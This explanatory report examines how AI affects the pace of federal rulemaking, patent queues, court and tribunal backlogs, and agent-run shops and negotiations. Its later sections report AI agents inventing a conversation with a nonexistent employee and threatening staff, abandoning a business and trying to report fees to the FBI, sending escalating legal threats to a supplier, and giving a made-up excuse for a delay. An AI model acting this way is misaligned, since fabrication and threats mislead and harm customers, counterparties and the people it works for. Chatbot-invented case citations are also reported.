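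The Committee to Unleash Prosperity's *AI Tool Will Help DOGE Eat Federal Regulations*, a supporter's account, puts the time needed to review 100,000 regulations by hand at 3.6 million hours and the saving from AI at 93%. That is 36 hours per regulation by hand and about two and a half with the tool. Thirty-six hours is just under the forty-hour horizon reported for the strongest models in late 2026, so an agent might now manage such a review about half the time, if horizons measured on software carried over to regulatory work. It is not clear what DOGE measured the 93% against, because the agencies GAO studied had no usable record of how long their staff spent on a rule.

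Even if the estimate is right, it covers only effort. Open Banker's *AI for Federal Rulemaking* points out that to revoke a rule, an agency has to propose the repeal, consider comments and publish a final rule, just as it did to create the rule, and also explain why it has changed course. A list of 100,000 regulations to delete is therefore an early step towards repealing them. An agency can put many repeals into one notice, but it still has to give reasons for each.

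The mass repeal had not happened by the end of January 2026. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, observed that the expected "avalanche" of submissions to OIRA had yet to appear and that the fate of DOGE's proposal was unknown. Accounts differ on whether agencies have used a related tool, SweetREX. Its developer, a DOGE associate, pitched it to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) as a way to find rules to cut, draft the proposal, analyse hundreds of thousands of comments and draft the final rule. The Center for Progressive Reform refers to its use by HUD and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, but Skerry, in *Trump's AI-ification of the Rulemaking Process*, writes that HUD has not said whether it deployed the tool.

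According to Skerry, SweetREX can also draft a direct final rule, which an agency publishes together with the proposal, without first waiting for comments. GAO's sample contained one, an FDA rule on ozone-depleting substances that took 11 months in total. The procedure let the FDA reduce the interval between proposal and final rule to zero without a language model.

### Does hurrying save time?

Supporters have a good reason to care about speed, because saving a year can decide whether a rule takes effect. James Burnham, formerly DOGE's chief attorney, told The Washington Post, in a report reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2025), that AI was a logical way to make progress in the "finite amount of time" of a presidential term. An EPA rule that took the average 5.5 years would not be finished within a four-year term even if work began on inauguration day. And since 1981, whenever the White House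 has passed to the other party, the new administration has recommended that agencies delay recently published rules.

Drafting and comment analysis do delay rules. Jones and Ünel's *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?* describes agencies hiring contractors to read large numbers of comments, which AI can process far faster. DOT has also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump returned to office, including more than 100 attorneys, so the remaining staff presumably have less time for each rule. If rules wait because staff are busy with other rules, faster drafting shortens the waiting as well as the work. This is the best argument for the tools, and a calculation that assumes fixed waits leaves it out. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* makes the more modest case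 that AI can search the whole regulatory code and flag duplicated or unauthorised provisions for staff.

The critics reply that a hurried rule is easier to overturn. Courts set aside rules that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", for example because the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. Ascher and Lewis argue that language models are prone to these errors because they invent facts, tend to agree with whoever prompts them and can lose track of long documents. They expect courts to require an agency that relies on a language model to explain the model's assumptions and defend its method, as agencies already must when they rely on a mathematical model. DOGE's presentation allowed a person 12 minutes to review each AI-written proposal, and Ascher and Lewis doubt that this would count as considering the matter at all.

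According to ProPublica's account of the meeting notes, Zerzan said "We don't even need a very good rule," a remark that would not help DOT in court. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports mounting concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which favours the deregulation, concedes that a court could well strike down a rule for errors, even small ones that are easy to correct.

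A ruling on grants suggests how judges may treat the question. DOGE used ChatGPT to decide which grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion, and terminated grants on that basis. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI*, the court held that the government had adopted ChatGPT's classifications and reasons as its own. An agency could not expect to escape responsibility for a bad reason by blaming the software. But the case concerned the Constitution and grants, so it does not settle what the Administrative Procedure Act requires of an AI-drafted rule.

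Whether hurrying a rule saves time overall depends on how much time the AI saves and how often courts strike down hurried rules. Suppose a court case takes a year, and an agency that loses has to start again but succeeds the second time. If DOT's plan saved the full 14 months, hurrying would lose time on average only if courts struck down more than about 37% of the hurried rules, even if carefully written ones always survived. If AI saved only one month of drafting, the threshold would be 2%. So the critics' argument about time is strong if AI only speeds up drafting, but fairly weak if the department really can go from idea to OIRA in 30 days. Safety is a separate objection. Mike Horton, DOT's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules and warned that people would get hurt.

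More human review makes a rule safer in court, but it also adds back many of the hours that AI was meant to save. Ascher and Lewis accept that agencies may never use AI in the extreme way they criticise. DOGE's former general counsel has written that lawyers and policy experts still have to do substantial work after the AI tools have run, and the EPA says that people will supervise its comment analysis throughout.

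### Getting a word in from outside

A company, union or campaign group that wants to change a rule has even less control over the calendar than a litigant. It can petition the agency at any time, but the agency decides whether and when to start. Some agencies choose to ask for information before they write a proposal. Once the agency has sent a draft to OIRA, outside parties can meet OIRA during its review, and OIRA posts information about those meetings. The comment period of 30 to 60 days comes next. An AI agent that writes an excellent comment in ten minutes can file it on the first day of that period, but the agency can still take a year or more to answer.

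The comment period also comes late. According to Jones and Ünel, agencies have largely settled a rule by the time they ask the public about it. Officials similarly told GAO that much of the investment in a rule comes before the proposal. The EPA based two of its drinking-water rules on the work of an expert panel that had met years earlier. An outsider with an AI that can read every notice in the Federal Register would still have had little say in those rules without a seat on the panel or access to a member.

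Learning from the result is also slow. In GAO's sample, the final rule appeared on average 1.6 years after the proposal, so someone who commented at the end of a 60-day period would have waited nearly a year and a half to see whether the comment had changed anything. If an agency issues a rule without a proposal, outsiders may have no chance to comment before it is final.

AI can help outsiders track more proposed rules. A small organisation that now has time to comment on five proposals a year could have an agent monitor every proposal and draft a detailed response to each one that matters to it. More comments would also mean more reading for agencies, which gives them a reason to sort comments by machine. A tool that records only whether a commenter is for or against a rule would miss a technical objection that the agency has to answer. Ascher and Lewis cite a federal appeals court's warning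 that an agency relying on badly skewed summaries of comments may breach its duty to consider them. An outsider whose objection went unread could make that argument in court, but would then have another wait for a judge.

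## Queues when filing becomes cheap: patents and self-represented litigants

The speed limits worked out for lawsuits and regulations assume fixed waits, but much of the wait at a court or agency is time spent in a queue. If AI cuts the work of writing a complaint from days to minutes, more people will file, and everyone behind them may wait longer. The American patent office publishes enough about its backlog to show how a queue builds. Most of the evidence on chatbots comes from lawsuits filed without a lawyer in American federal courts and from an Australian employment tribunal.

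### Nineteen hours of work, 22 months of waiting

An inventor who wants an American patent applies to the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), where an examiner decides whether the invention is new enough. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, according to Frakes and Wasserman, who study the office. In that time they read the application, search for earlier inventions, write a rejection, answer the applicant's arguments and often interview the applicant's attorney. The average wait for a first substantive response was 22 months in June 2026, according to Miller Johnson's *More Visibility Into Patent Timing at the USPTO* (2026).

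Nineteen hours of examination takes 3.3 calendar days, counting weekends, while the 22-month wait for a first response is 670 days. Even if the examiner did all the work before that response, which isn't the case, waiting would make up 99.5% of the time, compared with 94% in the contract case. About 190 working hours pass for every hour of examination. The 19-hour average is older than the figure for the wait, but doubling it would lower the waiting share only to 99%.

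The applicant spends nearly all of those 22 months waiting behind other applicants. In April 2026, about 777,000 applications had not yet reached an examiner, according to USPTO (2026). At 19 hours each, they would take nearly 15 million hours to examine, or a year's work for about 7,400 people. An AI that examined one application instantly would save that applicant three days. If AI halved the examination time for every application, the office could finish twice as many each month, and the wait would shrink by far more than three days.

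### How a 10% rise in filings can more than double the wait

Little's law, a basic result in the theory of queues, links the length of a queue to the time people spend in it:

N = λ · W

Here N is the average number of items waiting, λ is the number that arrive per month, and W is the average wait in months. If 40,000 applications arrive each month and each waits 20 months, the queue holds everything that arrived in the past 20 months, or 800,000 applications. The law holds for any queue that is stable over the long run, whatever order the office handles the items in.

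According to the US Patent and Trademark Office, the number of unexamined applications rose from 576,103 in 2020 to 837,928 in January 2025, and the average wait for a first response rose from 14.8 months to 20.5. Dividing the queue by the wait gives about 38,900 new applications a month at the start and 40,900 at the end. The queue therefore grew by 45% and the wait by 39%, while the implied rate of filing rose only 5%. The queue grew because the office was finishing fewer applications each month than it received. This makes the backlog poor evidence about AI, but it shows how long a wait can get without a surge in filings.

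Little's law doesn't predict how long the wait will be. That takes a model of how filings arrive and how quickly someone deals with them. In the simplest one, a single clerk handles filings in order. They arrive at random, and the time each one takes varies randomly around an average, s. The clerk's utilisation, ρ, is the share of time the clerk is busy, which equals λ · s. If W now stands for the average time from filing to completion, a new filing finds λ · W others ahead of it, by Little's law. Each of them takes s on average, and then the new filing takes s as well:

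W = λ · W · s + s = ρ · W + s

Solving for W gives s / (1 − ρ). Subtracting the handling time leaves the wait before the clerk starts, which is s · ρ / (1 − ρ).

Suppose that a filing takes the clerk one day on average, and that the clerk starts out busy 85% of the time.

| Change in filings | Utilisation | Average wait before handling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% fewer | 76.5% | 3.3 days |
| None | 85% | 5.7 days |
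| 5% more | 89.3% | 8.3 days |
| 10% more | 93.5% | 14.4 days |
| 15% more | 97.8% | 43 days |
| 20% more | 102% | Grows without limit |

When the clerk is at 85% utilisation, ten percent more filings make the wait two and a half times as long. Filings arrive in bunches, and the clerk needs spare time to clear each bunch before the next one comes. Idle hours in a quiet week can't be saved for a busy one. The extra filings raise utilisation to 93.5%, which cuts the clerk's spare time from 15% to 6.5%.

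A real court has many judges, who can share the load, postpone some cases and work late, so its waits are shorter at the same utilisation, but they still climb steeply near capacity. This steepness also means that a small speedup near capacity can shorten waits a lot. After the 10% rise in filings, the clerk could bring the wait back to 5.7 days by cutting the time per filing by 8%. Waits therefore depend largely on whether the institution gets faster at about the rate that filings grow.

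### Suing without a lawyer

For about twenty years, at least one side had no lawyer in about 11% of federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, tracked this share across more than 4.5 million cases and found that it reached 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. The number of such cases averaged 23,210 a year up to 2022 and reached 41,490 in 2025. Almost all the growth came from plaintiffs without lawyers. The number of cases with lawyers held steady, which suggests that most of the new self-represented plaintiffs would not otherwise have sued, although some may have dropped their lawyers, who then took on new clients.

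Everyone got access to chatbots at the same time, so Shah and Levy have no comparison group and can only compare the years before with the years after. They do look for patterns that AI use would be expected to produce. The growth is concentrated in cases where the main task is to tell a story on paper, such as civil rights and consumer credit, and almost absent from patent and securities cases. In all but six states, there were more filings in 2025 than in any year before chatbots. Shah and Levy also ran 1,600 complaints, some written by lawyers, through a commercial detector of AI text. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those from early 2026. None of this isolates the effect of AI, but any other explanation would have to account for why filings grew in these kinds of case, in nearly every state, in the same years.

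Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found much the same rise among self-represented plaintiffs, from 11.3% of filings before the release of ChatGPT to 16.9% afterwards. After the release, the share climbed about 0.7 percentage points a quarter faster than before, with no immediate jump, as one would expect if people took up the tool gradually. Cohen-Sasson also scored 12,842 self-represented complaints on three traits of chatbot prose: even sentence lengths, a varied vocabulary and words that chatbots overuse. Among complaints written freely instead of on a court form, the share with a high score rose by 13.9 percentage points.

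The high-scoring complaints cited more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per thousand words compared with 4.4 for the rest. Courts dismissed 61.1% of the high-scoring complaints and 53.6% of the others. This comparison can't show whether the chatbot's writing hurt the cases, because people with weak claims that no lawyer would take have more reason to use a chatbot. It also covers only cases that have ended, so it overrepresents those that ended early.

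Waits in the federal courts do not appear to have grown, although more filings would be expected to lengthen them. Shah and Levy found that about the same proportion of self-represented cases end within 180 days of filing as in 2015–2019. The results at 90 and 365 days are similar, and so are those for cases with lawyers. Total civil filings in 2025 were about 14% above their earlier average. In the single-clerk model, a rise of that size from 85% utilisation would make the wait six times as long. Either the courts had much more spare capacity than that, or judges and their staff now handle each case faster or work longer hours. Shah and Levy's data cannot show which, and they cannot yet show a delay in cases that go to trial, because those take almost three years.

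By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before chatbots. Each entry is a motion, a response, an order or some other step on the record. Part of the growth came from a rise in the average number of entries per self-represented case, from 16.9 to 23.3. The average for cases with lawyers also rose, from 18.2 to 22.5. By Little's law, if 79% more self-represented cases arrive each year and each lasts as long as before, a court has about 79% more of them open at any time.

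Judges differ on how much this has changed their work. In Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload*, a state judge in Washington says that people without lawyers used to file one or two motions, but "now they can file 10 motions in 20 minutes". The chief federal judge in New Jersey reports that self-represented filings there in 2026 were more than 80% above their 2024 level, with no additional judges or staff. James Boasberg, the chief federal judge in the District of Columbia, has noticed no significant increase on his own docket, although such filings in his court have doubled since 2019. He finds that AI makes these filings more sensible but longer.

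### An Australian tribunal falls behind

Waits seem to be growing in Australia. The Fair Work Commission, the national employment tribunal, hears unfair dismissal claims and approves collective pay agreements. According to its *General Manager statement* (2026), it received 44,039 applications in the ten months to the end of April 2026. That is almost as many as in the whole of the previous year, which was itself a record, and about 20% more per month.

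In an email released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2026), the tribunal's general manager, Murray Furlong, says staff were processing 57% of new applications within three working days, against a target of 90%. At the end of January 2026, the tribunal's members had 45% more matters on hand than a year earlier, and its staff had 55% more. If arrivals rose by 20%, Little's law implies that matters were taking roughly 20% to 30% longer. This estimate is crude because the queue was still growing and the mix of cases was changing.

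AI is probably part of the cause. *Drowning in dismissal claims* (Shannon and Rothfield, 2026) reports that 40% to 50% of applicants in dismissal cases use it, according to preliminary research by the Commission. Dynamic Business reports the Commission's rough calculation that the share of dismissed employees who contest their dismissal rose from 75.6% to 84.4% in a year. If that is right, more dismissals can't fully explain the rise in claims. But the research doesn't show how many applicants would have filed without AI. The Commission also had to cut its budget by about 11%, according to QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission President reveals ‘perfect storm’ as AI, funding cuts hit* (2026), and a court decision required it to rule on jurisdiction in about 1,400 cases. Losing staff raises utilisation just as extra filings do, so nobody yet knows how much of the delay is due to AI.

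### Polished filings and invented citations

A filing that took seconds to write can take a long time to read. Judges and clerks could once spot many hopeless claims quickly. In iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*, Justice Adam Hatcher, the commission's president, says this has become harder because AI can polish a weak claim and even invent facts to support it. Appeal notices now list many grounds, and the commission has to address each one.

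Some filings cite court decisions that don't exist. Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move* describes a database of AI-related cases, including 295 from Australia in which a court or tribunal identified a problem with someone's use of AI. Self-represented people account for 81% of the 295. Some of these cases involve real but irrelevant citations or inaccurate statements, so fewer than 295 must involve invented citations. The count omits cases in which the judge missed the problem or didn't mention it. It also doesn't show how often AI use leads to problems, because it leaves out people who used AI without trouble. Lawyers also cite invented decisions, and Judge Boasberg has seen them only in lawyers' briefs.

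Even a few fabricated citations create work, because a judge who has found one has to check the rest. Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* reports that Vera Scanlon, a federal magistrate judge in New York, recalled a brief that at first seemed to make sense but cited non-existent cases. Opponents have to check too, and often pay a lawyer to do it. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) cites a law firm for employers that counted a 49% rise in self-represented employment suits in a year.

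Slower reading and more filings compound each other's effect on waiting time. In the single-clerk model, 10% more filings lengthen the wait from 5.7 days to 14.4. If each filing also takes 5% longer to handle, the wait rises to about 56 days.

### Fees, penalties and faster institutions

Federal courts charge $405 to open a civil case, about double the median fee in state courts, but this has not kept the new plaintiffs out. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9% as filings rose, which implies that roughly three-quarters of the additional plaintiffs paid. The fee also covers the whole case, so plaintiffs pay nothing extra for each motion. Charging for each motion would reduce the courts' workload more than raising the filing fee, but it would fall hardest on people with good claims and little money.

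Penalties come after the institution has done the work. The Fair Work Commission ordered a former Aldi employee to pay A$1,230 for pursuing a doomed claim with AI-written arguments, and the law firm Ashurst advises employers to seek more such orders. In *People without lawyers are using AI to flood courts with lawsuits*, Thubron describes the case of Donald Sauve, a Minnesota man who filed a handwritten complaint that a federal court dismissed in less than a month. Three months later he returned with a typed complaint and 50 more filings, which he had prepared with ChatGPT and Claude. A clerk had to enter each one in the public record before the judge dismissed the case and ordered any further filings shredded. Such an order can stop one persistent person but does less about newcomers. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79% of the complaints that looked AI-written came from people with no earlier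 case in the data, compared with 70% of the others.

Disclosure rules take less work to apply. *President's statement* (Hatcher, 2026) published a draft rule that would require people who use generative AI to prepare a document to say so in it. This could help staff decide what to check first, but it depends on people being honest, and it won't shorten the queue unless it discourages them from filing.

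Courts and tribunals are also trying AI, mostly on routine tasks. Law360 reports experiments with debt collection cases and some of the more tedious parts of judging. The Fair Work Commission is developing a tool that checks pay agreements for problems before a member decides on them, and is considering an AI voice agent for its helpline. Its most promising change so far is a pilot scheme that may need no AI, in which staff contact both sides within about 14 days and try to settle the dispute informally. Early results suggest that many cases can end at this stage.

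Zuhn (2026) describes a US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) pilot in which an internal AI system searches for earlier inventions before an examiner opens the application. Examiners of design patents, which protect how a product looks, use an AI image-search tool, and the wait for a first response fell from 16.9 months to 14 in well under a year, according to USPTO's *Strong progress continues on design patent examination* (2026). For trademarks, the wait fell from 5.6 months to 4.45 in half a year, even though filings rose 7%, according to USPTO's *Reducing trademark pendency, improving processing*. The USPTO also reports that it cut the time to handle one routine notice from 25 minutes to 6 and nearly eliminated the backlog of those notices. These are the office's own accounts, and they don't separate the effect of AI from that of simpler procedures or harder work.

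The queue for ordinary patents has started to shrink. It was about 7% shorter in April 2026 than in January 2025, and this fiscal year the office has issued more first responses than it has received applications, for the first time in nearly a decade. But the average wait was 22 months in June, up from 20.5 months when the queue peaked. Applications getting a first response now were filed when the queue was near its longest, so applicants will notice the improvement late.

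Speed can also lower quality. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, followed individual examiners through promotions that reduced their time per application. After a promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. Lasting differences between examiners cannot explain this change, though their added experience might explain some of it. Examiners may be able to work faster without harm if AI does part of the search well. But if managers cut the time per application before the tools are good enough, the office will grant more invalid patents, and some of the resulting disputes will add to the queue in the courts.

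Cohen-Sasson argues that litigants will adopt AI faster than courts, because anyone can open a chatbot today, while a court has to buy a tool, test it and satisfy ethics rules. The growing backlog at the Fair Work Commission fits that view. The patent office is a counterexample, perhaps because much of its work is routine and its managers can redesign it. The federal courts are in between. They have kept up so far, but Congress fixes the number of judges, and the work per court is growing much faster than the number of cases.

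### Who gains from a longer wait

A queue also delays people who did not contribute to its growth. According to Furlong's email, the Fair Work Commission has been taking longer to approve collective pay agreements as dismissal claims have surged. If a pay rise depends on that approval, workers who have never used a chatbot get it later.

Delay usually helps whoever already has what the dispute is about. Suppose the customer in the contract case owes $500,000 and would have to borrow at 8% a year to pay it. Each year of waiting saves the customer $40,000, unless the court adds interest. The supplier may accept a poor settlement just to get paid. An agency that never decides an application has in effect refused it. In Vermont's federal court, self-represented filings rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100, mostly from people suing over stalled immigration cases, according to The Decoder's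 *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*. Shah and Levy see this as one group of litigants choosing a favourable court, so it isn't typical, but it shows how delays at an agency can create a queue at a court.

Delay does not always favor the more powerful party. If a court has suspended a new regulation while it hears a challenge, every extra month helps the challengers. Whichever side benefits, cheap filing is more useful for delaying change than for bringing it about, because a party can cause delay without winning any of its motions but needs a judge's time to get a ruling.

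So far most of the new filers are plaintiffs, who want the court to act, and they compete with one another for the same judges. An AI agent that ran a thousand lawsuits at once could do the work for all of them, but if it filed them in one court, they would compete in the same way, and each could have up to 999 of the others ahead of it in the queue.

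## Counterparties: agents that trade and negotiate over weeks

Court rules set deadlines for each side, but a supplier who hasn't answered an email may be busy, uninterested or about to reply. The sender has to decide whether to wait, write again or try someone else. METR's self-contained tasks involve no such decisions. The best evidence on how AI agents handle these decisions comes from experiments in which agents run small businesses or haggle on people's behalf. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests agents this way, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran most of these experiments.

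### A month in charge of a fridge

For about a month in the spring of 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* explains that the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack. It could search the web, email wholesalers, keep notes and pay Andon Labs staff by the hour to restock. It needed the notes because the shop's full history was too long for it to read at once.

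Claudius sold to real customers, but its email tool couldn't send mail outside the experiment, and Andon Labs staff posed as its wholesalers without telling it. Claudius therefore waited for suppliers in real time, but no outside firm with other customers decided how long those waits lasted.

The shop lost money. Claudius sold metal cubes below cost, and when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sell online for $15, it only said it would keep the request in mind. Some of its mistakes matter more in work that lasts for weeks. After an employee asked why it gave staff a 25% discount when 99% of its customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also referred to a conversation about restocking with a Sarah at Andon Labs, who did not exist. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened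 to find another restocking service. A lawyer who abandoned a negotiating position within days, or cited a conversation that never took place, would endanger the client even if each letter were well written.

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It also gave Claudius a database of customers, orders and deliveries, a tool for setting itself reminders, and payment links so customers could pay before it ordered anything. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was an instruction to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer waits, which were more realistic. Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions together, so it's impossible to tell from the results how much of the improvement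 came from a better model.

Employees still had to deliver the goods and get the agents out of trouble with customers. Claudius and a second agent, which acted as its chief executive, were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for the following January. An employee had to tell them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. The shop did worse when Wall Street Journal reporters took over as customers. The AI started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism.

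### Two months of business in five hours

Project Vend grew out of *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. The agent emails wholesalers, orders goods, sets prices and instructs a second agent to fill the machine. Each use of a tool advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours, and the agent can skip to the next morning at any time. Another language model writes the wholesalers' replies, which arrive the next day, and the goods follow a few days later.

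One person also tried the simulation and covered 67 simulated days in five hours. Five hours of work is less than one calendar day under the conversion used for the contract case, so waiting accounts for 98.7% of the 67 days. Two months of vending would therefore be about a five-hour task on METR's scale.

The models of early 2025 sometimes did this task well and sometimes failed completely. Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the person, but its worst run ended at $476, less than it started with. The failures usually began on the expected delivery date given in a wholesaler's email. The agent told its assistant to stock the machine that morning, but the goods sometimes came later in the day, so the assistant reported an error. Checking again in the afternoon would have solved the problem. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead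 declared the business closed and, when the $2 fees continued, tried to report them to the FBI as a crime.

This simulated waiting leaves out much of what makes real waiting difficult. Most runs took five to ten hours of real time. The longest covered 222 simulated days, so if it took ten hours, the simulated clock ran more than 500 times as fast as a real one. Nobody replaced the model or changed its software during a run, as a firm might during a two-year lawsuit. Wholesalers with a real email address always answered the next day, so the agent never had to interpret a month of silence. News arrived in one batch each morning. The clock moved only when the agent acted, so it had unlimited time for each decision.

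A newer version adds some of these difficulties. It lasts a full simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, customers who demand refunds, and deliveries that arrive late or never, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives final balances of $3,591 for GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. In August 2026, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported a record average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5.

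An agent that gave up over a late delivery could hardly earn that much on average, so the strongest models probably no longer collapse the way models did in early 2025. Even so, Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year, more than five times the record. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, because TechRepublic says the record came from a contest between rival machines.

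The final balance also can't show how well an agent waited, because an agent with good prices can make money while missing deliveries and annoying its suppliers. *AutoVend* (2026) observes that the other recent simulations it lists, including a supermarket and groups of up to four online stores, also score agents mainly by accumulated earnings.

### Resuming, noticing and following up

A language model receives only the text that its software gives it. Unless that text includes the date, the model can't distinguish a reply that took a minute from one that took a month. None of the shop experiments directly measured whether agents keep track of elapsed time, but they provide some evidence on three abilities that an agent needs in a long negotiation.

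Resuming work after a gap depends on keeping good records and consulting them. In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary of each day and never looked at it again. When Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini agents a working memory of between 10,000 and 60,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of recent history, those with more history did worse. Agents didn't tend to fail when their memory filled up, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 simulated days afterwards. Claudius's improvement with a customer database and a checklist suggests that an organised file matters more than a long one, as it does in a law office.

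Newer agents still lose track of their own decisions. In 2026 Andon Labs opened a real shop in San Francisco managed by Luna, an agent built on Claude. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written the relevant policy itself but needed an outside reminder before applying it. This is only one incident, but an agent working alone on a lawsuit might not get such a reminder.

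Noticing what has changed during a gap is a separate skill from keeping notes. An agent with perfect notes can still act on them after they have gone out of date, as the vending agents did when they treated an expected delivery as an actual one. Agents can recover from this mistake, as Gemini 2.0 Flash did after hundreds of unproductive messages. It noticed that a supplier's email was dated later than its own attempt to restock, worked out that the goods had since arrived, and made some sales.

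Gaia2, a benchmark from Meta, tests this skill more directly. *ARE* (2025) describes 800 scenarios in which an agent uses simulated apps for email, shopping and similar errands. Time runs continuously, and events change the situation while the agent works. In *Gaia2* (2026), the designers can schedule an event for a fixed time, a set interval after another event, or when some condition is met. For example, a friend could cancel dinner four minutes after the agent books the table. A program then compares the agent's actions with correct ones the designers wrote in advance. An agent that carries out its original plan perfectly will still fail such a scenario. In Vending-Bench, by contrast, nothing new arrives until the next morning.

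Some Gaia2 scenarios also require the agent to act at a particular time or after a particular event, without a new instruction. These come closest to testing whether an agent follows up at the right time. In the worst example of following up, from Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Haiku paid for goods, checked its inventory once, too early, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. Although the goods had since arrived, it emailed the supplier every day, threatening legal action with notice that shrank from 30 days to one second.

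An agent can also follow up too little. When Backlund and Petersson removed the $2 daily fee, GPT-4o mini did not sell more. With no charge for letting time pass, it seemed to get stuck skipping from one day to the next instead of looking for sales.

A self-set reminder, like the one Claudius had in the second phase, determines when the agent returns to the matter, but the agent still has to judge whether to write again. After ten days without an answer, a polite follow-up may prompt a supplier to reply, but an opponent considering a settlement offer may read it as a sign of weakness. A simulation can test that judgment only if its counterparties react to impatience as people do.

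### When both sides use agents

Much of the waiting can disappear if the other side also has an agent. In December 2025, Anthropic had Claude agents buy and sell the belongings of 69 employees for a week. According to *Project Deal* (2026), each employee received a budget of $100 and spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to buy or sell and at what price. The agents then posted offers on Slack and bargained in ordinary language. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met afterwards to exchange the goods.

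Software called on the agents in random order, and they could not consult the people they represented, so the bargaining never paused for a person's reply. That saved time, but one participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, which he could have prevented with a single message. In a lawsuit, the client decides whether to settle, so a lawyer's agent would have to stop and ask, and the client might take a week to answer. A client could authorise the agent in advance to accept anything above a certain sum. That would shorten the negotiation, but the agent might accept an offer that the client would have refused after learning something new.

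In one exchange about arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, an agent explained a late reply by saying that life had been busy since it moved into a new home. Anthropic suspects the model was imitating a person writing online. The invented excuse did no harm there, but in a commercial dispute, a false reason for a delay could damage trust or become evidence of bad faith.

The experiment also tested whether a better model gets a better deal. In two of four parallel markets, a random half of the agents used Claude Opus 4.5 and the rest used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Participants rated deals by the two models as equally fair, so those with the weaker agent apparently didn't notice their disadvantage. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.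 The participants were colleagues trading small items, and their agents had little reason to stall, unlike the customer in the contract case, who has good reason to stall even with a faster agent.

### Is waiting cheap for an agent?

Lawyers work on other cases while they wait on one, but they can keep only so many in mind. An AI agent can stop running until an email arrives, using no computing power in the meantime, and copies of it can work on a thousand cases at once. The long waits in a lawsuit would therefore add little to the cost of running an agent.

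The cost of reading the file supports this. The figures below assume that an agent handles the contract case for the 1,026 days from filing to trial, reads a 30,000-token summary each time it wakes, and pays $2 per million tokens. They also assume that 200 messages or rulings arrive during the case.

| When the agent wakes | Times woken | Tokens read | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 24,624 | 739 million | $1,477 |
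| Once a day | 1,026 | 31 million | $62 |
| Only when something arrives | 200 | 6 million | $12 |

The price and the number of messages are assumptions, and drafting would cost extra. But even if the agent woke every hour, waiting would cost less than a few hours of a senior lawyer's time. Waking only for new messages is cheapest, but the agent would also need reminders to notice when an expected reply hadn't come. Reminders add little to the cost.

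Agents don't always stop when there is nothing to do. During Project Vend's second phase, staff sometimes woke to find that Claudius and its chief executive had been messaging each other all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic eventually stopped this with firmer instructions. More recently, Andon Labs handed a Stockholm café to an agent called Mona. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that in November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days Mona's token costs equalled or exceeded revenue. A stopped agent uses no tokens, so Mona must have been doing a lot of work for very few customers. The same token costs would matter much less in a $500,000 dispute.

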